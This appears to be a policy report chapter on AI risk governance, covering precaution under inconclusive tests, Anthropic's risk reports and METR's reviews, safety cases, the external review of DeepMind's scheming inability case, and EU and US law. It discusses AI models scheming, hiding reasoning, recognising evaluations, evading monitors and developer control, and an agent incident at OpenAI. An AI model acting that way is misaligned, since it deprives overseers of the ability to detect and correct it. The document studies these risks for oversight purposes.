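The two companies applied safeguards by default, as a precaution, while keeping the product on sale. Blocking a narrow range of biology questions, like requiring gloves for a new chemical, inconveniences most customers little, although biologists with legitimate questions lose more. The decisions were also easier because both companies had safeguards ready. If a test were inconclusive about a more serious threshold, for which nobody has adequate safeguards, a developer would have no easy precaution to take.

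OpenAI has since taken the same approach to cybersecurity. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in that category without definitive evidence that it met the definition. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its danger thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, to give itself time to respond. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, and it added safeguards while it continued its assessment. An alert threshold deals with uncertainty in advance, but only if it is low enough and the test is sensitive enough to show in time that a model has reached it.

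Other companies' policies come closer to requiring safeguards only after there is evidence of danger. Amazon, for example, promises safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Under that wording, Amazon doesn't have to add safeguards if the results are inconclusive. It may be more careful in practice, but outsiders can't hold it to that.

Anthropic has moved away from a strict trigger. Under the third version of its policy, it publishes regular reports grading the risk of several dangers from the models it is using. Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, objected that this version abandons the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.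 Flexibility has some value, because a threshold written two years earlier may measure the wrong thing. Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to take precautions when a model is plainly dangerous but still below it. If he is right, outsiders can learn little from the written threshold about what a developer will do, and the decision depends on the judgement of people who want to release the model.

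Companies sometimes take precautions that no threshold requires. In August 2026, after a security incident involving an agent under internal testing, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The issue of X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) that covered this also reported that the company had delayed a model's release for a safety review. OpenAI took these steps after something had gone wrong, so they don't show what it would do if a test were inconclusive.

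Companies' rules for inconclusive results cover only the dangers on their lists. Ten of the twelve policies do not list manipulation, so those developers would not have to act on a worrying but ambiguous result from a persuasion test. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but does not treat cyberattacks as a separate danger. Its section on misalignment also excludes honest mistakes and careless code. Mowshowitz thinks that exclusion matters because he regards most of the harm in OpenAI's incident as a by-product of an agent pursuing something else. A developer could establish that a model has no harmful intentions and still not know whether it would do serious damage while pursuing an ordinary goal.

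### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment as its models have improved. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment to "low".

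In its argument for the new rating, Anthropic divides misalignment into the kinds it knows about and the kinds it doesn't. It then divides the unknown kinds into *pervasive* misalignment, which would appear across a wide range of situations, and *context-dependent* misalignment, which would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, the expected damage is the probability that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

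Anthropic considers the harm from known misalignment to be low. It thinks severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely because it would probably have shown up in training or testing. It is less confident about context-dependent misalignment, since a model might behave badly only in situations that no test reproduces. It expects its monitoring to catch most of the remaining misalignment.

Much of this depends on the claim that the models lack strong *covert capabilities*, the ability to plan and carry out harmful actions without leaving signs. As evidence, Anthropic cites the models' poor results on tests of whether they can reason without writing it down, leave things out of their written reasoning and disguise what they do. Anthropic accepts that if this claim is wrong, several of its other claims fail too. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the models may have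 stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise evaluations more often, than the company believes. The claims, if accepted, would make the risk very low, but Anthropic rated it "low" to allow for its uncertainty about them.

Raising a rating because the evidence is incomplete is a form of precaution, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the weaknesses as well as the argument. But a higher rating doesn't by itself restrict what the models can do. It changes the outcome only if someone has decided in advance to respond differently to "low" than to "very low".

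On October 20, 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

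These conclusions are consistent, because a person may be harmless either through good intentions or through lacking the means to do harm, and evidence that they lack the means does not show that their intentions are good. METR accepted that the July models probably lacked the means but treated the question of their aims as still open. This kind of reassurance does not last long, because developers are working to make the next models more capable, and METR had already been unable to find the upper limit of Mythos 5's capabilities with its own tasks.

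Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Those examples made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so in this case the withheld information indicated more risk.

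Mowshowitz also doubts Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause a catastrophe would have to reason about it many times, and that monitors would catch it at least once. He replies that the company failed to notice for months that some of its evaluations had internet access, and found out only through a search prompted by events at OpenAI. This is fair evidence about whether Anthropic notices unexpected things in its records, but it is less direct evidence about the monitors, since a system designed to look for harmful plans might catch one even if nobody had thought to check for a network fault.

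METR's later work on automated research also combined agreement with doubt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had much more access this time, including extensive non-public data. But according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic withheld from readers a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it was confidential and could speed up other developers. Even researchers at METR and Anthropic, who could see the evidence, remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret it.

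## Safety cases: requiring an argument that an AI system is safe

METR had no power to stop Anthropic from using its models, no matter how weak it found the argument in the August 2026 risk report. Regulators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways often have that power. Operators must give the regulator a safety case before they can operate, and the regulator can refuse a licence if the safety case does not persuade it that the operation is safe enough.

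Under a safety case requirement, an operator must give reasons to believe its system is safe enough, not just report whether a danger was found. An operator that has run no tests can hardly do this.

### Accidents that led to safety cases

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to a 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. Under the older approach, regulators wrote detailed rules and checked that operators followed them, but an operator could follow every rule without asking whether the plant as a whole was safe. With safety cases, the regulator sets a goal, and the operator, who knows the plant better, has to show how it will achieve that goal.

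*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method spread after other disasters. Offshore oil companies had to adopt it after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Railways followed after a fire at King's Cross station in 1987 and a crash at Clapham in 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn as one standard type of diagram.

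Regulators lost faith in checking compliance with rules, but that doesn't show that safety cases work better. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries have adopted safety cases because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they help. Most people who work with safety cases consider them effective, but they have usually invested a lot in the method. Better evidence would be hard to get, because serious accidents are rare and no government is likely to randomly assign nuclear plants to different kinds of regulation.

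### What goes into a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The *objectives* define "safe enough". In one example, the chance that a model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million per year. The *arguments* break the objectives into smaller claims that together imply them. The *evidence* supports those claims and can include test results, expert judgements and mathematical proofs. The *scope* sets out the conditions under which the case holds, such as which version of the model it covers, who can use it and for how long. The developer has to write a new case if it later improves the model beyond an agreed margin.

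A safety case has to rely heavily on argument when the objective is that strict. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one in ten million per year from experience alone would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect early cases to use easier objectives, such as keeping a model below a capability threshold. The developer also has to explain why a model below the threshold is safe enough, which a company may simply assume in its safety policy.

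A reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe, so the developer has both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments about AI into four families:

- *Inability*: the model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
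- *Control*: the safeguards around the model would prevent a catastrophe.
- *Trustworthiness*: the model could cause a catastrophe, but it reliably behaves as its developer intends.
- *Deference*: AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge that the model is safe.

They expect developers to start with inability and move down the list as models become more capable. Developers have the most experience gathering evidence of inability, and Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting the other three families. Inability is therefore the easiest argument to support, but progress in AI will eventually make it false.

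Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere have since published safety case templates and sketches, including one for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their policies. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and uses them to build a catalogue of claims, arguments and evidence that developers can reuse. Most of this work consists of methods and illustrations, so outsiders can examine few finished cases.

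### A small case with a gap

Suppose a company wants to offer a new model for one year to anyone with an account. Customers could use it on the company's website or connect it to their own software. The company's main claim is that the model gives someone with basic scientific training no serious help towards a biological weapon. The company divides this claim into five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
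|---|---|
| 1. The tests cover the stages at which such a person would most need help | A report by biosecurity specialists, which outside experts have checked |
| 2. The model does badly on those tests, even after retraining to bring out its best performance | Test scores, with details of the elicitation |
| 3. People with the model plan no better than people with only the internet | A controlled trial |
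| 4. Connecting the model to specialist biology software makes no important difference | None |
| 5. The model will not become much more capable during the year | A safety margin in the test results, and a commitment to write a new case after any major retraining |

The main claim follows only if all five sub-claims are true. The company tested the model only by itself, so it has no evidence for the fourth. In an ordinary safety report, it could publish the good results for the second and third sub-claims and never mention biology software, but in the safety case, readers can see that the main claim depends on an unsupported sub-claim.

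A reviewer can record the gap as a *defeater*, a reason to doubt a claim or a step of reasoning. Here the defeater is that the model might give serious help when someone connects it to biology software, though this possibility isn't evidence that the model is dangerous.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers can also attach a probability to each claim. Suppose the company is 95% sure of each of the four supported sub-claims. It is only 70% sure of the remaining one, the fourth in the list, because it relies on how older models performed with such software. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 57%. If a good test raised the company's confidence in the fourth to 95%, the total would rise to 77%. The remaining 23% is the chance that at least one sub-claim is false, not the chance of an attack, since a sub-claim can be false without anyone coming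 to harm. Small doubts still add up quickly in a long argument, even before anyone questions whether the tests could have found the danger.

The company has three honest ways to respond to the defeater.

The company can get the evidence by repeating the tests with the software connected. A good result removes the defeater, while a bad one shows the company before release that its main claim was false. If the result is inconclusive, the defeater remains.

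The company can narrow the use by offering the model only on its own website, where customers can't connect other software. This adds a new claim that needs evidence, because a patient user could copy text back and forth by hand. The company can't narrow the use if it publishes the model's weights, since it then has no control over what people connect to the model.

Or it can decide not to deploy the model, at least until it has the evidence.

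Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, give similar advice to the executive who has to approve a release. The executive lists everything in the case that they don't fully understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. If it doesn't, they record the gap and move on. If it does, they must fill the gap, rely on someone else's understanding and explain why that person deserves trust, or treat the gap as a reason not to decide. Relying on an expert is reasonable for the second sub-claim, because a specialist can explain the test scores, but it doesn't help with the fourth, because the results an expert would need to interpret don't exist.

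Safety engineers accept some remaining risk. British regulators ask operators to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", the point at which a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. To make that comparison, an operator needs an estimate of the remaining risk. For the fourth sub-claim, the company would have to justify basing its estimate on older models, just as a chemical company has to justify read-across.

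### Hazards that nobody listed

If the company runs the missing test and the result is good, the case will have evidence for every sub-claim, but it will cover only biological weapons. Even for those, it depends on whether the specialists behind the first sub-claim thought of every important way the model could help. If they missed one, no empty cell in the table would show the omission.

Engineers in traditional fields have systematic ways of listing hazards. In *failure modes and effects analysis*, they list the ways each part of a design, such as a valve, can fail and work out how each failure would affect the rest of the system. In a *hazard and operability study*, they go through the design with a fixed set of prompts, asking, for example, what would happen if the flow through a pipe were higher or lower than intended, or reversed. These methods can miss hazards, but the design gives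 engineers a definite set of parts to work through.

Clymer and colleagues adapted failure analysis for AI in six steps:

1. Define the whole system and the decision about deploying it.
2. List the unacceptable outcomes.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the model.
4. Divide the system into smaller ones.
5. Assess whether each smaller system could cause an unacceptable outcome alone.
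6. Assess whether several could cause one together.

If nobody includes an outcome in the second step, it will also be missing from the fourth, fifth and sixth. Clymer and colleagues recognise a related problem with inability arguments. The developer's testers have to be about as good as real attackers at finding dangerous uses, which can be hard to show because the testers are unlikely to think of every strategy.

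An AI model has no equivalent of the list of valves and pipes. Developers train it towards a simple goal, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. Lee and colleagues therefore consider it infeasible to list every hazard before the system operates, and in January 2026 they proposed a pattern called *discovery-driven evaluation*. The developer claims only that the system is safe for certain tasks, in a stated setting and with stated controls, and tests it under realistic conditions. When the developer finds a new hazard, it works out the cause, fixes it, tests again and records each step in the safety case. In their example, the model leaks hidden instructions, and the developer responds by filtering them.

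This is an improvement on a case that stays the same while the model changes, but it mostly records hazards that somebody has already found. If a developer stops finding new hazards, there may be none left, or the developer may have run out of ideas for finding them. Lee and colleagues ask for evidence of complete coverage, but a developer can measure coverage only against a list of what needs to be covered.

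The pattern's limits on what a system can reach, or how fast it can act, offer some protection against many kinds of harm, including ones nobody predicted. A model with no connection to the outside world can't attack other organisations' computers, even if it has the skills to do so and nobody knows. But these limits help only if they work. Anthropic believed its evaluations were cut off from the internet when some were not.

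A developer could also estimate how many hazards its search has missed, with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams look for hazards separately. One finds 20, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, which suggests that it found about half of all hazards. The total would then be about 30, of which the teams have found 25. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Real teams read the same papers and tend to miss the same obscure hazards, so the true total is probably higher. Even so, very little overlap between the lists strongly suggests that many hazards are still missing.

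Lists from other fields also help identify risks. After brainstorming the risks of an AI agent that writes software, Barrett and colleagues compared their safety case with British government guidance on employees who betray their employers. They found possibilities the case had missed, such as an agent manipulating staff or helping a dishonest employee gain access to systems and data.

Someone also has to decide which harms are serious enough to include. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, such as those causing billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level, and who should decide. If the developer chooses the list, it can make the case look stronger by leaving out a hazard for which it has no evidence. A regulator can reduce that temptation by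 setting a minimum list, but then the case also depends on which hazards the regulator thought of.

### Two trials of DeepMind's case

The most thoroughly examined safety case for a frontier model is Google DeepMind's 2025 case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns *scheming*, or covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model inside the company could cause severe harm only if it could hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can and had *situational awareness*, a basic understanding of what it is and where it is operating. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

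Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April 2026. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for stating its argument unusually clearly. But they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it in deciding to release the model. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. DeepMind also had not made clear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search.

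They also challenged the claim that causing severe harm takes exceptional stealth. Two software failures did serious damage without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

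The second example falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both examples were also accidents, whereas a saboteur would need at least enough stealth to make a harmful change look innocent. But the CrowdStrike failure shows that a single bad change can pass ordinary checks and cause severe harm. DeepMind supported its claim mainly by comparison with human employees, whom ordinary oversight has usually stopped from doing such damage. The reviewers considered this an intuition more than evidence.

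The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on the particular tests DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. DeepMind itself had listed some defeaters, or reasons the case might fail, and said the case would still hold in the near future. It didn't estimate how much risk those defeaters left or explain why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so some of the missing material may exist inside the company.

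Barrett, who led the review, and Bloomfield, who took part in it, then worked with others to see whether a customer could reuse the case. They invented a company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants to use Gemini 2.5 to write its software. Team members played the safety expert who writes RobotCorp's own case and the executive who must approve it.

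In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues reported that DeepMind's safety case was of little use to RobotCorp. The case relied on DeepMind's internal oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. Barrett and colleagues concluded that what DeepMind called an inability case was really a control case. The harm threshold was also too high for RobotCorp, which wanted to keep losses below $10 million, a hundredth of the $1 billion that the reviewers had taken as DeepMind's threshold. The defeaters from the first review were still unresolved.

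The team narrowed the use to a coding agent for RobotCorp's product developers. It designed new controls, limited the case to three months and required fresh checks before the company could switch to a new version of the model. The team still listed 18 defeaters, all but one of them unresolved. In the end, it changed the decision so that the executive would decide only whether to pay for more controls and evidence, and would leave deployment until later.

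RobotCorp is fictional, and the second study is not an independent check on the first because the same two people helped to lead both. But the mismatch between DeepMind's assumptions and a customer's situation doesn't depend on their judgement of the tests, and anyone who buys a model has the same problem. Carmakers and railways deal with it by requiring suppliers to state the conditions under which a part is safe, much as a chemical company tells its customers how to handle a solvent. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to state such conditions for their models and to tell customers how the models can fail.

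### When the case becomes paperwork

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. The official inquiry found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases like this one, which only confirm what their writers already believe.

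AI developers face a similar temptation, because they usually want to release the model they are writing about. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* includes the objection that asking researchers to argue for safety encourages them to reason towards the answer they want. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued for similar reasons that developers should instead concentrate on gathering evidence and publish reports on risk. Joshua Clymer replies that writing safety cases has clarified his own thinking, for example by making him notice that a problem can be too rare to show up in tests but common enough to occur in use. Both effects are plausible, and writing a safety case may help a researcher who is looking for weaknesses but mislead a manager who wants approval.

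Feakins and colleagues think the main fault in much of the work on AI safety cases is that it treats the case as something to write when the model is finished. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to begin the case before training, keep a log of hazards and record what they did about each one. For hazards involving weapons, this could include removing dangerous material from the training data. They say that AI researchers who borrow the name "safety case" without such methods can't use the record of other industries as a reason to trust the result.

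Starting the safety case early gives a developer more choices. If it discovers a gap in the case a week before launch, it can only delay the launch or narrow the model's use, while a year earlier it could have changed the training. The criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend building the case during development and updating it after release. Early planning can't replace tests on the finished model, since nobody knows beforehand everything it will be able to do. Feakins and colleagues give an example with evidence from every stage of development, but it covers only two hazards, weapons and a model that hides its real aims. They say there are many others, so their method also depends on which hazards are listed.

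The usual answer to motivated reasoning is to have someone else look for reasons the case is wrong. Buhl and colleagues want separate groups to write the case, review it and make the decision, with outsiders involved. DeepMind's reviewers tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy by writing three *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments against the main case. They criticized DeepMind for relying on its tests, for relying on human oversight, and for presenting evidence about the model but too little about how the company works.

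Clymer and colleagues earlier proposed that regulators review a "risk case" alongside every safety case, as a court hears both sides. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases began as a replacement for safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That is a reason to be careful with the format, but the counter-cases show that a deliberate search for contrary evidence can find problems the developer left unresolved.

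A safety case can also become mere paperwork if the person who approves it doesn't understand it, which becomes more likely as companies use AI to write long, convincing documents. Barrett and colleagues propose testing whether that person understands the case, for example by having them defend it without help from AI or find the mistake in a plausible argument written by an AI system. Barrett and colleagues designed such tests for RobotCorp but have not tried them on anyone.

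Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking after release whether the safety case still holds, and to withdraw approval if it doesn't. ECHA has no such power over a chemical with a bad dossier. Careful review takes time, though. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case needed about four months of full-time work between them for one round of comments, which didn't include a reply from DeepMind or a second review.

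## Who must prove what in AI law and in proposals for it

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the most capable AI models. None of these laws requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, whereas a nuclear operator needs approval before running a plant. The developer must supply evidence about certain dangers, but it mostly decides for itself whether that evidence is good enough.

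| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the developer must supply | Who decides on release | If the developer has tested nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Evaluations and a risk assessment | The developer, though the European Commission can step in later | It has broken the law |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A public safety framework, and the results of the assessments it promises | The developer | It has broken the law if its framework promised tests |
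| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | A safety protocol and a risk assessment | The developer, but the bill prohibited a release that carried unreasonable risk | It would have broken the law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, duties start in January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | The developer | Much the same as SB 53 |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. *Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

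A developer that hasn't evaluated its model therefore breaks the law even if the model is harmless. The Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). As under REACH, the regulator doesn't have to find a sign of danger first.

Once a model is on the market, the burden of persuasion falls largely on the European Commission. The Commission's *Article 92* allows its AI Office to test a model if the developer's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. But under its *Article 93*, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if that evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". An inconclusive result would probably not be enough. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary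 and appropriate". That phrase sets no standard of evidence, so a court may have to decide how much evidence a recall requires.

The Act also temporarily grandfathers older models, giving those that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office began enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It prefers to start with informal talks, which the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", and to use its formal powers where talks are not enough. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after the incidents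 with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In November the Commission was still gathering facts, and asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

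The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four months of full-time work. At that pace, 36 people could review roughly a hundred such cases a year if they did nothing else. Overseeing even a handful of companies could take more work than this suggests, because the DeepMind case covered only one danger in one model, and the reviewers relied on DeepMind's tests instead of running their own.

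### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary, and most of the relevant developers have signed, though Meta declined in July 2025. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

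Signatories must assess four dangers for every model the Code covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Only two of the twelve company policies that METR compared in 2025 named manipulation, so the Code adds at least one danger to those that most developers' policies name.

Developers must also look for risks that are not on the list. They compile possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using past incidents and what they know about similar models. The Code gives topics to consider, including public mental health, critical infrastructure and concentration of power. Developers then decide which of these risks are systemic. Some of their tests must be open-ended, to look for unexpected behaviour, and they must keep monitoring the model after release.

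This goes well beyond the policies of most companies, which promise almost nothing about unknown dangers. A developer that took the mental health prompt seriously might have tested for flattery before releasing an update like OpenAI's bad one to GPT-4o. But the developer chooses which risks to keep on the list, and the Code counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. A developer can therefore drop a serious danger because weaker models pose it too.

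To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer defines measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached, and adds a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation and safeguards that might fail. Suppose a company sets a danger tier at 60% on a test of help with weapons, and thinks that better elicitation could add 15 points. A model that scores 50% is below the tier but within the margin, so the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back until it can justify calling the risk acceptable. An inconclusive result therefore formally counts against release, but the company chooses both the tier and the margin, and could have set them at 70% and 10 points if it wanted to release the model.

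The developer has to justify these choices in a report to the AI Office. The report must include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which addresses the complaint that developers' published reports give outsiders too few examples to interpret the scores. The public may see only a summary. The report is normally due by the day of release, but the AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith send the full version up to 15 business days later. The developer can release the model without waiting for an answer, whereas a REACH dossier must at least pass a completeness check before the first sale.

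Some models can skip part of this work through a form of read-across. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces this part of the Code, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if three things are true:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher, apart from negligible or minor differences, on quick tests of both general ability and the dangerous ability in question.
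- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

The second condition is sensible because a general test alone can miss a large gain in one ability, as it would have with Anthropic's Model 2.

The weak point is the reference model. It must either have been through the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The developer must know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A lack of grounds for concern is poor evidence of safety if nobody has looked for risks, so a developer could justify a new model by comparing it with one that was never assessed. The gap matters less each month because few developers want to sell a model no better than those of mid-2025.

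The Code also requires independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to a safe one. A developer that searches early and can't find anyone qualified may go ahead without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty. The Code suggests that evaluators usually need at least 20 business days for each danger, while METR had ten for its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.1.

### California and New York

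California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

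An early draft of the bill offered lighter duties to developers who could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in a model. The final bill relied less on developers proving that a model lacked such capabilities. In a lawsuit, the state's attorney general would have had to show that the developer had been careless or that the risk was unreasonable. But releasing a model after an inconclusive test could itself have been careless, so the bill gave developers a reason to find out whether the model had hazardous capabilities before releasing it.

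Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He then asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement. Their report of June 2025 emphasised transparency, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

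SB 53 applies to models above the same 10^26 threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a biological attack or a model evading its developer's control. With each new model, the developer must publish summaries of the assessments its framework requires and their results.

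No official decides whether the framework is adequate. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that fails to publish its framework, fails to follow it, or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk. So what a company must do after an inconclusive test depends on what it wrote in its framework. Releasing a model without extra safeguards after such a test would have broken Anthropic's 2025 policy but would not break Amazon's.

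Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects that laws like SB 53 measure a model against standards that its developer set. Engineers usually define safety as freedom from risk that society would not tolerate, and a company can fully comply with its own framework while the risk stays above that level. Singhal is right that compliance doesn't prove safety, but SB 53 does make voluntary promises binding. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate. The law only partly offsets this by requiring companies to publish and justify any important change to their frameworks.

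A dispute in February 2026 was partly about how to read a company's own framework and partly about a capability that nobody could measure well. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It had no definitive test of that ability and relied on indirect ones.

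SB 53 covers companies' internal use of models more broadly than the AI Act does. It requires large developers in California to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The AI Act's definition leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, so it may not cover a model like Anthropic's internal Model 2.

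New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee the developers. Both states considered banning unreasonably risky releases but settled on requiring companies to publish their plans and follow them.

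### Proposals that developers must show safety first

Akash Wasil, who works on AI policy, argued in 2023 that a company should have to provide evidence that its model is safe, and that a government or government-approved body should review that evidence. Wasil thought some people were wrongly putting the burden of proof on outside evaluators, because they talked as if a company should be free to release any model in which those evaluators had found nothing wrong.

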